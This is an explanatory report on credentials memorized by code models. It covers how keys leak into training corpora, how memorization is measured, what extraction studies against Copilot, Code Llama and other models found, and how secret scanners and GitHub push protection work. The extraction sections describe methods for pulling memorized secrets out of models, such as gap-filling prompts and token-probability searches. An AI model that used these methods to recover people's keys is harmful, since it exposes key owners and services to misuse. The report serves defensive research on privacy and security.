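# Memorized credentials in code models: secret scanning, data cleaning, unlearning and revocation compared

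## How credentials enter code models and what it means to memorize one

A code model is a language model trained mostly on source code. Programmers use code models to complete lines as they type, write functions from descriptions and, through agents, change whole projects. Much of the training code comes from public repositories, where developers regularly leave credentials. A credential, or secret, is a string that grants access to a system, such as an API key, token, private key or password. If a model memorizes a credential during training, it can later reproduce it in a completion for a stranger.

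An application programming interface (API) is the part of an online service that other programs connect to. A developer who wants maps in an app signs up with a mapping service, which issues a long random string, the API key. The app sends the key with every request, and the service looks up the account that belongs to the key, bills it and returns the data. Often the service makes no further check on who is asking, so anyone who copies the key can run up the bill or read the data. Some services split the credential in two. Amazon's cloud, for instance, requires an access key ID and a separate secret key for sensitive requests. The split gives limited protection because the two halves are often published together. In *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) examined files containing one half of such a pair on GitHub, the largest code host. For every key type they tested in newly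 committed files, the other half was within five lines at least 80% of the time.

### Why keys end up in public code

The safe habit is to keep the key in a separate store and have the program fetch it at run time. Hard-coding means writing the key directly into a source or configuration file, which takes one line and works at once. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* describes developers connecting services, testing some calls and committing a working prototype before anyone has asked where to store the keys. They also copy sample configurations, along with any hard-coded keys in them. A commit is a saved change in Git, the version-control system that GitHub uses. Git also keeps earlier versions, so a key deleted in a later commit usually remains readable in the history.

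Meli and colleagues made the first large count. They monitored new public files for nearly six months from October 2017 and also searched a snapshot of 3.4 million repositories. They found 201,642 different keys in more than 100,000 repositories, and thousands of new ones appeared every day. Their count, which is now old, is a lower bound because they searched for only 19 distinctive formats and excluded passwords.

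GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it has an interest in a large number. The total also depends on how it identifies secrets, because only 55.4% of the finds have a format that belongs to a known service. The rest are generic strings, such as passwords, that software has to judge from randomness and context. However, GitGuardian reran its newest false-positive filter over the data back to 2021, so a change of filter doesn't explain the rise from 11 million that year. Commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained secrets at about twice the general rate over 2025, though the gap had closed by December.

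### From a commit to a completion

Take an invented service, Fernmap, whose keys consist of the prefix `fern_` and sixteen characters drawn from the capital letters and the digits. A developer commits this line to a public repository:

```
maps_key = "fern_Q7XK2M9TVB4HZ83D"
```

Some months later, someone assembling a training corpus downloads the file along with millions of others. In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with one such corpus, which holds 50 gigabytes of code in about five million Python files. Its makers had extracted the files from GitHub through Google's BigQuery service. In 2018, Meli and colleagues searched a GitHub snapshot on the same service and found strings matching their key formats in about 100,000 files.

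Software then cuts each file into tokens, which are short runs of characters, and training begins. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights (the model's internal numbers) so that the true token becomes likelier. Formally, training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th token of the file and p is the probability that the model gave it after the tokens before. With ordinary code a model can lower this loss by learning rules, for example that an open bracket must close. Sixteen random characters follow no rule. The only way to do well on them is to store them.

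Later, another programmer types `maps_key = "` in an editor and pauses. If the model has memorized the first developer's key well enough, it suggests that key as the completion.

People can break this chain at four points. The corpus builder can delete the key or replace it with a placeholder before training. Whoever holds the trained model can alter its weights so that it no longer outputs the key. A scanner can detect the key as text, either in the model's output or in the original commit. Fernmap, the issuer, can revoke the key, which makes every surviving copy useless.

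### What counts as memorized

*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines extractability in a way that fits code editors. A string s is extractable from a model if, for some strings p₁ and p₂, the training data contains p₁, s and p₂ in a row and the model produces s when given p₁ and p₂. In the Fernmap case, p₁ is the code up to the opening quotation mark and p₂ is whatever follows the key. Chu and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the model gets only the text before s, and s must be its most likely continuation. Both definitions test a string only in its original context. A key that fails the test in one context may still be stored in the weights and appear in another, so the number of extracted keys is a lower bound on the number a model has stored.

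Extraction is all or nothing. Memorization accuracy measures the degree. One gives the model the true tokens up to some position, asks for the next, records whether its top prediction is right, then moves on one position, again with the true tokens. For a string of N tokens this makes N − 1 predictions, since nothing comes before the first token:

memorization accuracy = correct predictions / (N − 1).

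Suppose the Fernmap key splits into ten tokens: `fern`, `_` and eight pairs of characters. After `fern`, a model might predict as follows.

| True next token | _ | Q7 | XK | 2M | 9T | VB | 4H | Z8 | 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | _ | Q7 | XK | 2M | 4T | VB | 4H | Z8 | 3D |

Eight of nine predictions are right, so the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. The model would not have produced a working key, even though the score suggests a leak. On its own, it would have written `4T` in the fourth pair, and a service rejects a key with one wrong character. The score also doesn't reflect that the tester corrected the mistake before asking for the next token.

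The score also needs a baseline. Chu and colleagues ran five code models on code that was not in their training data, and the average memorization accuracy was between 41% and 54%, because so much of any program is predictable. They use these averages as thresholds and treat training samples that score above them as at risk. The averages come from whole pieces of code, though, and a random key is much harder to predict. A model that had not been trained on the Fernmap key would probably get the underscore and miss the rest, for a score of 1/9, or 0.11. A score of 0.45 on a bare key therefore suggests that the model has stored part of it, even though the same score on an ordinary file may not indicate any memorization.

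A string in a model's output that looks like a key may be a plausible, memorized or live secret. A plausible secret has the right format and looks random, such as `fern_` followed by any sixteen random characters, whether or not it ever existed. A memorized secret was in the training data and the model can reproduce it exactly, though it may have stopped working years ago. A live secret still grants access when someone finds it. The literature blurs these distinctions by using "valid" in two senses. Meli and colleagues call a key valid if it is a true instance of its format, and they never tried one against a service. In GitGuardian's figures on how long leaks last, a valid secret is one that still works.

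A code model is very unlikely to produce a real, randomly generated key by chance. Huang and colleagues give the form of an Amazon access key ID as a fixed prefix followed by 16 characters, each drawn from 36 symbols, which allows 36¹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁴, different strings. If a program generated a billion such strings at random and someone compared them all with a list of a hundred million known keys, the chance of even one match would be about 1 in 80 million. An exact match therefore means that the key came from the training data or the prompt, and the experimenter has to rule out the prompt. This argument doesn't apply to passwords that people make up, because a model could combine a pet's name and a year without having seen that password.

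### What makes memorization likelier

*FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset paper on how models take in facts, describes the greater ease of extracting repeated samples as the most widely corroborated finding in the field.

Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained pairs of three-billion-parameter models on web text mixed with book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. Exact recall of the excerpts rose with the number of copies, whether the model had learned to write from left to right or to fill a gap in the middle of a text, as code assistants often must. However, the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) leaves open whether duplication affects memorization equally strongly in code and prose.

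In the newly committed files that Meli and colleagues collected, a key with a single owner appeared in 1.52 files on average, and one appeared in 5,502. But the keys that repeat most are often the least dangerous. Nearly half of the private keys they found for RSA, a common encryption scheme, were copies of the most common 0.1%, which many developers shared and were probably test keys. In a sample reviewed by hand, the researchers judged 75% of single-owner RSA keys to be sensitive, compared with 38% of those with several owners. The keys a model memorizes most firmly may therefore include many that protect nothing.

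*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that the memorization rate rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. The rate varies considerably between model families, however, and a more capable model does not always memorize more. Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorize a piece of text.

Transformers can memorize strings that have no pattern or meaning, though there is some evidence that random text is harder to memorize. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, cites a study in which text with lower entropy, meaning less randomness, was easier to memorize. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, compared with about 83 bits in the random part of a Fernmap key. The models stored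 between half a bit and one bit per parameter, and larger ones needed fewer exposures. After long training on random strings, a model with 57 million parameters memorized some new ones after a single exposure. The experiment doesn't show that a code model will memorize a key it has seen once, because these models were trained only on random strings, and a string counted as memorized if 90% of its bits were correct, which would not be enough for a working key.

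The last factor is the prompt. Huang and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, list longer prompts alongside model size and duplication as a cause of verbatim recall. The model is more likely to reproduce the original continuation when the prompt includes more of the original surrounding text. The position of that text also matters. When von Arx and Dieudonné moved a fixed amount of context from after the gap to before it, the share of true tokens that appeared among the model's top 40 candidates rose from 77.6% to 85.5%. If that holds for code, the imports and variable names above a missing key help the model recover it more than the lines below do.

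### Other routes into training

Public repositories are the best-measured source of leaked keys, but training data has others. Meli and colleagues note that a targeted web search can find files containing passwords and keys, and a crawler that gathers web pages for training can reach the same files. Companies also fine-tune models (train them further) on their own private code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. A model fine-tuned on such code could expose one team's key to another team in the same company.

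Coding assistant sessions are another source of training data. Since 24 April 2026 GitHub has trained models on data from its assistant, Copilot, unless the user opts out. The data includes prompts, accepted suggestions and the code around the cursor. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) applies this policy to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans and exempts Business and Enterprise customers. Students and teachers who get the Pro plan free are also exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

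GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning as stored. But Copilot processes private code while its owner works on it, and that code can enter training unless the owner has opted out. A developer on a personal plan who opens a private configuration file containing a key may send the key along with the surrounding lines. GitHub says it applies filters designed to detect and remove sensitive data, but it does not say how many keys they catch. Opting out stops only future collection. Some institutions have responded with their own rules. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, for example, bars personal Copilot plans for university code unless the user has switched training off and obtained written approval in advance.

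GitHub describes its change as in line with established industry practice. Anthropic reportedly does something similar, training on users' chats and coding sessions unless they opt out, according to a news teaser on an aggregator's page, FeedBagel's *GitHub Updates Copilot Data Usage Policy*. Because the teaser is second-hand and not Anthropic's own wording, a developer with keys in open files would do better to check the settings of the account in use.

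## What extraction studies have found in code models

Researchers have gotten code models to output hundreds of strings that match keys in public repositories. They have confirmed that very few of these keys still work, partly because they avoid testing keys that belong to other people. Most published counts therefore include secrets that are plausible or memorized, but not confirmed to be live.

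### Six tools and 900 gaps

Huang and colleagues tested two commercial code assistants (GitHub Copilot and Amazon CodeWhisperer), two open models (Code Llama and Stable Code) and two chatbots (Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT). They ran the tests between July 2023 and March 2024, so the results describe older versions of these tools. They chose 18 types of secret from cloud, messaging, payment and other online services. For each type, they took 50 public GitHub files that contained one, removed the secret and asked every tool to fill the gap, which made 900 prompts per tool. The code assistants' optional filter for suggestions that match public code was off.

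A tool can fill such a gap harmlessly. Copilot sometimes left it empty, wrote a variable name or inserted code that fetches the key at run time, as a careful programmer would. To pick out the plausible secrets, the researchers required a string to have the right format, look random, contain no simple pattern such as four identical characters in a row, and contain no common English word. They measured randomness by the Shannon entropy per character,

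H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, leaving out any fixed prefix. The sixteen random characters of the invented Fernmap key are all different, so each has p = 1/16 and H is 4 bits. A string of twelve Xs and four Bs scores only 0.81. Copilot's correctly formatted strings averaged 4.46 bits, and the researchers discarded those below 2.34, which is three standard deviations lower.

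These filters cannot distinguish a memorized secret from an invented one, so the researchers searched GitHub's public code for the plausible strings. They counted an exact match as a memorized secret and noted whether it was the string they had removed from that file (a match in its original context) or one from elsewhere.

| Tool | Suggestions | Plausible secrets | Matches on GitHub | In original context | Outside it |
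|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 | 200 | 103 | 97 |
| CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Code Llama | 194 | 100 | 24 | 11 | 13 |
| Stable Code | 70 | 52 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemini | 551 | 445 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| ChatGPT | 353 | 96 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The researchers also give slightly lower totals of plausible secrets for Gemini (444) and ChatGPT (94), which makes no practical difference.

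Copilot's numbers are large partly because it offered up to ten suggestions per missing key, while CodeWhisperer offered one. CodeWhisperer restored the key in 11 of 900 files (1.2%), and Copilot did so in at most 103 (11%).

For every tool, most plausible secrets had no match. The share that matched ranged from 24% for Code Llama to 2% for Gemini, with Copilot at 7%. Gemini also had the highest share of plausible suggestions, at 81%, so how well a model imitates a key's format is a poor indicator of how many keys it has memorized.

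About half of the matches across the six tools, 132 of 265, appeared outside the original context. In the Fernmap example, the model would put the first developer's key into a different developer's file. The person prompting the model does not need to know where the key came from, or that it exists. The researchers also wrote 90 prompts that were not based on any original file. Copilot responded with 103 plausible secrets, eight of which matched public code. Code Llama produced one match, and the other four tools produced none.

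For Copilot and CodeWhisperer, files that led to a match, in or out of context, tended to be longer than files that led to none. The researchers accepted differences at p < 0.10, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. They also conclude that files that led to in-context matches were longer than those that led to out-of-context matches, but the tests they cite compare each group only with the files that led to no match.

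### The two keys that worked

The 200 secrets this study found in Copilot are strings that also appear in public code. Most of them could have stopped working years earlier, although people sometimes retell the study as the discovery of 200 working secrets.

Checking whether a secret works requires sending it to the service that issued it. Huang and colleagues did this for only three of the 18 types, all test keys from payment companies (Flutterwave, Midtrans and Stripe). Developers use these keys in a sandbox, where no real money moves. Two of the strings worked, and both were Stripe test keys given as samples in Stripe's documentation. Five of the six tools produced one of them, and four produced the other.

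The two keys are evidence of memorization, since several models from different companies produced the same random strings. Stripe had published them for anyone to copy, so they are poor evidence of harm. The researchers saw no need to notify anyone. They tried no keys of the other 15 types, so it is unknown how many of Copilot's 200 matches were live secrets.

Deliberate extraction also differs from ordinary use. Huang and colleagues cite an internal trial of Copilot, reported by Ziegler in 2021, in which the tool rarely reproduced its training data. That result is compatible with the later extraction results because the trial used an early version of Copilot, and the later prompts all had a gap where a key belonged.

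### Credentials among other personal data

*CodexLeaks* (Niu, Mirza and colleagues, 2023) looked for all kinds of personal information in Codex, the OpenAI model that then powered Copilot. The researchers wrote 512 prompts and collected five outputs for each, 2,560 in all. An automated filter used the model's token probabilities to estimate which outputs were likely to come from the training data, and kept 1,443. The researchers then kept the 124 that appeared between 1 and 100 times on GitHub, since a string with hundreds of copies is unlikely to be private. Two of them read these outputs and judged 43 to be leaks.

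The researchers report that about 8% of the prompts produced leaks. The leaks make up 1.7% of the outputs. Only four of the 43 leaks fall in the category they call secret: two under passwords, PINs and tokens, one private key and one item of biometric authentication data. One of the password examples, which they print partly masked, appears to be a hash, the scrambled form in which a server stores a password. A hash cannot normally be used to log in. The researchers did not use any credentials to log in.

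Niu and colleagues found leaked secrets in 0.6% of the outputs meant to elicit them, compared with a rate of 2.8% for identifying details such as email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. They attribute the lower rate for secrets to GitHub's secret scanning, which warns owners about exposed keys. Their set-up may explain part of the gap, because they limited each output to ten tokens and a long random key often needs more. Their software filter also discarded some genuine leaks. When they tested it on three models whose training data they could obtain at least in part, it kept between 72% and 89% of the memorized outputs. The count of four leaked secrets is therefore probably too low, but it doesn't support the idea that Codex was full of easily extracted passwords.

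Thirty of the 43 leaks concerned someone other than the subject of the prompt, often a person whose details appeared nearby in the same file. None of the four secrets was of this kind. The researchers also searched GitHub for the prompts behind the 43 leaks to see whether a search would have worked as well. They read only the top results and found personal information for nine of the prompts. For personal data at least, the model produced information that a quick search would have missed.

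Niu and colleagues reported their findings to GitHub and OpenAI. GitHub acknowledged that users upload private material and pointed to its procedure for requesting removal, but did not address the leak from the model. OpenAI had not replied when the paper appeared. Removing a file from GitHub can at most keep it out of future training data, because a model already trained on the file retains whatever it memorized.

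### How memorized and invented keys differ

A user who sees a plausible secret cannot tell whether the model memorized it or made it up. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that the model's token probabilities differ between the two cases. They compared 311 real and 311 fake secrets from StarCoder2, an open model with 15 billion parameters. They counted a secret as real if the service accepted it or, when they could not confirm it that way, if it appeared on GitHub and was not merely a usage example.

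The model usually assigned low probabilities to the first few tokens of a real Google key. The probabilities then rose and stayed high, and by the tenth token they were above 0.9 for all 100 real Google keys in the sample. At that point, many tokens in invented keys still had probabilities scattered between 0 and 0.9. The chosen token also had a larger lead over the next candidate in real keys than in invented ones.

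A likely reason is that many memorized keys fit the same surrounding code, so the model initially divides its probability among them. After a few characters, only one memorized key still fits, and the model assigns high probability to the rest of it. This doesn't happen with an invented key, because there is no memorized string for the model to reproduce.

The effect is easy to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a model has memorized the Fernmap key and gives its first pair of characters, `Q7`, a probability of 0.10. The second pair gets 0.60 and the remaining six get 0.98 each. The probability of the whole key is the product,

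0.10 × 0.60 × 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.053.

An invented key whose eight pairs each have a probability of 0.50 has an overall probability of 0.50⁸, or about 0.004. The memorized key is roughly 14 times as likely overall, but less likely at the first step. A tool that always picks the most likely next token would start with the invented key and might never show the memorized one. A model can therefore store more keys than appear in its ordinary suggestions.

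Invented keys also tend to have more single-character tokens than real keys, whose tokens tend to be longer. Some invented keys become repetitive, which lowers their entropy as they get longer.

Nie and colleagues used these differences to search five open models for six types of secret, with 1,200 prompts for each model. They obtained 1,076 real secrets, ranging from 95 in StableCode-3B to 358 in Code Llama. They obtained 230 from the same models using the earlier method of Huang and colleagues. This partly replicates the earlier result, because a second team recovered memorized keys with the same method, mostly from other models.

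Both teams tested the 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. One found 24 matches from 900 prompts, and the other found 358 real secrets from 1,200 prompts. The types of secret and the rules for counting also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the search method alone. Still, it shows that a low extraction count is weak evidence that a model has memorized little.

Nie and colleagues count 1,076 secrets as real without separating the keys that a service accepted from those that they only found on GitHub, so the number of live keys is unclear. The total also combines results from five models, so the same key can be counted several times. Some of the 1,076 may be documentation samples, because Stripe test keys were the largest group and Stripe's own sample keys, which several models reproduce, would pass a check with the service.

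Results for eight other types were much lower. From 100 prompts per type and model, the researchers obtained 1,139 plausible secrets, of which 81 were real: 47 Stripe "live" keys, 23 Google client secrets and 11 Amazon access key IDs. (Stripe calls a key "live" if it is for a real payment account, whether or not the key still works.) The other five types yielded no real secrets. Amazon key IDs are very common on GitHub, and the researchers suspect that the models had mostly memorized widely shared examples.

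Sample keys also misled the classifier that the researchers had trained to recognise tokens from real secrets. On the model DeepSeek-Coder, only 47% of the tokens the classifier labelled as real came from real secrets, which the researchers attribute to a sample key that the model had memorized. High token probabilities can indicate that a string is memorized, but not that it is a real secret.

### Sensitive strings in five million files

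These studies sample a model with a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. Chu and colleagues instead ran a pattern-matching scanner over the training data, a corpus of 5.3 million Python files. After they excluded email addresses containing the word "example" and local IP addresses, 939,665 files, or about 18% of the corpus, had at least one sensitive string.

That 18% covers more than credentials. The scanner detects email addresses and IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network) as well as API keys and SSH keys, which are used to log in to remote computers. A programmer's contact email in a copyright notice counts the same as a private key, so the figure is not a useful estimate of the share of files that contain a credential.

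The researchers then measured how well two small models, CodeParrot-small and CodeGen-350M-Mono, predicted the sensitive strings. They left out files where the sensitive data lay beyond a length limit, to save computing time.

| Model | Files examined | Files above the threshold | Share of files examined | Share of all 5.3 million files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot-small | 473,994 | 376,740 | 79% | 7.1% |
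| CodeGen-350M-Mono | 501,549 | 363,806 | 73% | 6.9% |

The last column shows the 7% figure that Chu and colleagues report. It understates how often the models passed the test, because the researchers examined only about half of the flagged files. But the test is lenient, since a file counted as memorized if memorization accuracy on its sensitive strings exceeded about 46% for one model and 49% for the other. A model could pass by predicting half of an email address, and many addresses end in the same few domains.

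The thresholds are the models' average scores on unseen code in languages missing from their training, such as Ruby and PHP. Using these languages probably makes the test even easier to pass, because a model trained on Python should predict unfamiliar Python better than unfamiliar Ruby. If so, the thresholds are too low for Python files, and some strings that the model could partly guess are counted as memorized.

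A smaller collection from the same study is better evidence of near-exact recall. For each of five models, including the more recent Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the researchers gathered 10,000 samples whose sensitive strings the model predicted with a memorization accuracy of about 0.9 or higher. They drew random groups of 32 for a later unlearning experiment and let the models continue the text without correction. On average, 75% to nearly 100% of the ten-token sequences the models wrote also occurred in the true text. Each model had evidently stored thousands of sensitive strings well enough to reproduce most of them. These samples also mix credentials with contact details.

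### Differences between types of secret

The low rate for secrets in Codex could mean that random keys are harder for models to memorize than names and dates, or that fewer keys were in the training data. A controlled experiment can rule out the second explanation by training a model on the same number of secrets of each type.

In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on code containing 100 API keys from each of five providers, then tried to recover the keys from the models' output. Their best results, averaged over the providers, were 35 of 100 keys from DeepSeek-Coder-7B, 35 from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 49 from Llama 3 8B. The paper is a preprint from September 2026, so it may not have passed peer review.

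Recovery varied widely around the averages. Of 100 keys of each type, the researchers recovered 56 to 65 Google keys, depending on the model, but only 6 to 17 OpenAI keys. They recovered 5 Stripe test keys from one model and 60 from another. Key type and model therefore both affect recovery. The experiment does not isolate the cause, which could be key length, how a model splits the key into tokens, or what the model had learned before.

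Yang, Velasco and colleagues examine the same question for a wider range of sensitive data in *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics* (2025). According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, the paper treats memorization as dependent on the type of data. Yang's team fine-tuned open code models and recorded the probability the model assigned to each sensitive token, and how much it varied, over successive passes through the data. They then linked these patterns to later success in extracting API keys. On this account, a single memorization rate for "sensitive data" can mislead because it averages over strings that models learn in different ways.

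Even when models had been fine-tuned on data containing the keys, most of the plausible strings they produced were invented. Under Zhao and colleagues' mildest test conditions, between 2% and 24% of the plausible strings were real keys, depending on the provider. The large number of unmatched strings from Copilot is therefore unsurprising.

The preprint reports an improvement over earlier methods of up to 57.1% in its introduction but up to 25.0% in its conclusion. The lower figure matches the largest average gain in the main results, from 28 to 35 keys per hundred, but none of the gains listed there matches 57.1%. Asking the models directly already recovered between 28 and 44 keys per hundred, and the new method added between five and seven.

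Fine-tuning on a small set of code that contains keys exposes a model to those keys far more intensely than training on a whole crawl of GitHub does. The recovery rates are therefore closer to what a company might see if it fine-tuned a model on its own repositories without removing the keys first, and they don't estimate recovery from a general model.

### Newer deployed models

Zhao and colleagues also tested three deployed systems and show six strings from them. Qwen3-27B returned two keys in DeepSeek's format and one in Google's. GPT-Codex 5.3 returned one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned two. All six strings matched public code on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether the keys worked, so they may have expired or may never have protected anything.

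These results suggest that the problem persists in tools newer than those of 2023, but they don't show how common it is. The six strings are selected examples, and the researchers don't report how many attempts they made or how many false keys the systems produced. They also don't say, in their account of this test, whether the systems could search the web. A coding agent with web access could copy a key from a public page without having memorized it.

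The three systems also come from different developers. All three probably trained on overlapping public code, so one exposed file could reach several models. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that a single leaked training file can affect key owners and service providers as well as the model's developer.

### What a match on GitHub proves

The researchers could not see the commercial systems' training data, so most of the counts of memorized or real secrets above rely at least partly on GitHub searches. A chance match is so unlikely that a match is strong evidence the model had been exposed to the string before. Huang and colleagues removed the other secrets they could recognise from each file so that the tools could not copy them from the prompt.

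The argument from chance has a weakness, because invented keys are not truly random and a model may offer the same one to many users. If one of them accepts the suggestion and publishes the code on GitHub, a later search will find the key there even though the model made it up. The filters for repetition and low entropy remove the crudest invented keys. Checking when the matching files first appeared would help to exclude the rest, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues report doing so.

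A match does not show that the string is live or was ever secret. It could be a documentation sample, a test key shared by many projects, or a key its owner revoked long ago. When the string appears outside its original context, a match also does not show which copy the model learned from.

A match on GitHub shows that the string is still public. Anyone who can search GitHub can find it without a model, although they may have to know what to look for. Keys that survive only in the model's weights are more worrying, either because their owners deleted them from GitHub or because they came from private code. A GitHub search doesn't find these keys, so researchers count them as made up by the model. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this for secrets that have expired and disappeared from GitHub, so they treat their count of real secrets as a lower bound.

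The 2,502 plausible secrets from Copilot that had no match could therefore include some the model had memorized. A model's developer could check such strings against the training data. The issuer could check them against its records, which would also show whether each key still works.

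## The case for scanning model output and commits

Secret scanners search text for strings that look like credentials, so they can block a Fernmap key in a completion whether the model memorized it or made it up. The programmer loses little, because an invented key doesn't work and a memorized one belongs to someone else.

A scanner needs only the text, so it can check the output of any model, including commercial ones whose weights customers can't inspect. If Fernmap changes its key format, someone can write a new pattern and add it to the scanner the same day. Removing the new keys from the training data would have no effect until the developer retrained the model.

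The same scanner also catches secrets that people type themselves. In a sample of about 20,000 repositories where Copilot was active, GitGuardian found at least one leaked secret in 6.4%, compared with 4.6% of all public repositories. Copilot may have suggested some of those secrets, or its users may have been in more of a hurry, but a scanner is useful in either case.

### How a scanner recognises a secret

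Most scanners first look for strings in a known format, which they describe with a regular expression. The one for Fernmap keys, `fern_[A-Z0-9]{16}`, matches the prefix `fern_` followed by sixteen capital letters or digits. Huang and colleagues wrote such patterns for 18 types of secret by generating ten keys for each service and noting what they had in common. They then inspected up to 100 matching files per type. On average, 99.2% of the matches were correct, and only Stripe test keys (98%) and eBay client IDs (87%) fell short of 100%. The false matches were function names, variable names and fragments of longer random strings.

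Patterns work this well only for keys with a distinctive format. Keys from Mailchimp, an email service, consist of 32 hexadecimal digits followed by `-us` and a number. Without that ending, they would look like a common type of file hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Patterns work less well for passwords, which have no set format.

The next check is randomness, measured by the entropy per character. In a string of twelve Xs and four Bs, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so

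H = −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) ≈ 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits.

When all sixteen characters differ, H is −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits. A scanner with a threshold of, say, 2.5 bits discards the string of Xs and Bs and keeps the varied one. But the formula ignores the order of the characters. `ABCDEFGHIJKLMNOP` also scores 4 bits, so Huang and colleagues added a separate filter for ascending and descending runs, repeated characters and repeated short blocks.

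Entropy is even less useful for passwords. The invented password `rover-fern` scores 2.65 bits and the ordinary variable name `maps_count` scores 3.32, so any threshold low enough to flag the password would also flag the variable name. Harmless strings can also be random. In 2024 the GitHub user m417z complained in *Push protection false positive, push declined (and it's not even enabled)* that GitHub kept blocking an automated update to a file of hashes.

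Scanners also look for words that indicate a placeholder. "EXAMPLE" was the word Huang and colleagues' filter caught most often in Copilot's output. They ignored matches shorter than four letters and exempted eBay IDs, which normally contain names and other words. A word filter will occasionally discard a real key. With a list of 1,000 four-letter words, about 1 in 130 randomly generated Fernmap keys would contain one of them.

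The surrounding code often settles doubtful cases. Compare these two lines:

```
build_id = "Q7XK2M9TVB4HZ83D"
request.headers["Authorization"] = "Q7XK2M9TVB4HZ83D"
```

Both lines contain the same string, but only the second uses it to log in. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes giving a language model a few such clues to check an alert, for example that the program later passes the value to a database client. The clues usually come from a single file, because sending more code adds noise and cost. In GitHub's test, this step removed 75.76% of alerts that customers had already confirmed as false. The sample contained no real secrets, so a step that rejected every alert would have scored 100%, and the figure doesn't measure how many real secrets would be wrongly dismissed. GitHub says detection remained strong but gives no number.

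A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to combine signals like these. It helps most where secrets lack a distinctive format or the text is messy. *Secret Breach Prevention in Software Issue Reports* (2024) tested detectors on 54,148 GitHub issue reports, in which users describe bugs in free text. Patterns and entropy alone caught most secrets but also flagged many harmless strings, and trained models did better. Chatbot answers, which mix explanation with code, probably pose similar difficulties.

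Finally, a scanner can check a detected secret with its issuer, as GitHub does for some Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Slack tokens. This shows whether the secret is live, which analyzing the text cannot establish. Some issuers also revoke reported keys automatically.

### What GitHub blocks at the push

A scanner can check a completion before the user reads it, a file while it is open in the editor, or a push, which uploads commits to the code host. GitHub's push protection blocks a commit that contains a recognised secret before GitHub accepts it. According to GitHub's *What is push protection?*, it covers uploads from the command line, edits and file uploads on the website, and requests to GitHub's API.

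GitHub's push protection has two versions. The version for user accounts is on by default and stops the user from pushing secrets to public repositories. The version for repositories is off until an administrator turns it on, and it requires GitHub Secret Protection, which is free for public repositories. A developer who pushes to a private repository therefore has no push protection unless the organization has set it up.

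Two GitHub product managers told InfoQ (2023) that push protection "only blocks secrets with low false positive rates". An organization can add its own patterns, so Fernmap could have GitHub block its keys in Fernmap's repositories without waiting for GitHub to support the format everywhere.

By default, anyone with write access to a repository can bypass its push protection by choosing a reason. GitHub creates a closed alert if the reason is that the secret is used in tests or is a false alarm, and an open one if the developer says they will fix the problem later. It also logs the bypass and emails the administrators who follow the repository. If push protection is on only at the account level, a bypass creates no alert.

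Bypasses can be legitimate. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* lists false alarms, secrets that are already exposed and due for replacement, and old code that a team is moving before cleaning it up. But developers have also used bypasses to push working keys. In 2024 GitHub introduced a stricter option, delegated bypass. GitHub's *Secret scanning's delegated bypass controls for push protection (public beta)* says it was meant for organizations where people were pushing many live secrets past the block. A developer without bypass rights must now ask a reviewer for approval if the organization uses this option. If the reviewer refuses, the developer must remove the secret before GitHub will accept the commit.

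A scan can also run out of time. If it does, GitHub scans the commits after the push, according to a 2024 copy of *About working with push protection*. In a public repository, anyone can copy a key in those commits before the later scan runs.

### Passwords and the cost of finding them

GitHub handles passwords differently, using a language model to find them and raising an alert after the push. Push protection did not cover passwords when this feature became generally available, according to GitHub's *Copilot secret scanning for generic passwords is generally available* (2024). The alerts go to a separate list, and the feature works only in organizations' repositories with Secret Protection. GitHub's *Enabling generic secret detection for AI-detected secrets* tells administrators of those repositories to switch it on. If a model suggests a memorized password and the user commits it, GitHub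 will at best report it once it is in the repository.

GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes how the company built its detector. The first version gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an inexpensive model, the contents of a file and asked it to report any passwords. It did reasonably well on GitHub's own test cases but failed badly in some customers' repositories, where it could not interpret unusual file types. The developers added examples from those customers and used a larger model, GPT-4, to confirm the first model's findings. This reduced false alarms without missing more passwords, but it took more computing power. Asking the same model several times made the answers more consistent but no more precise.

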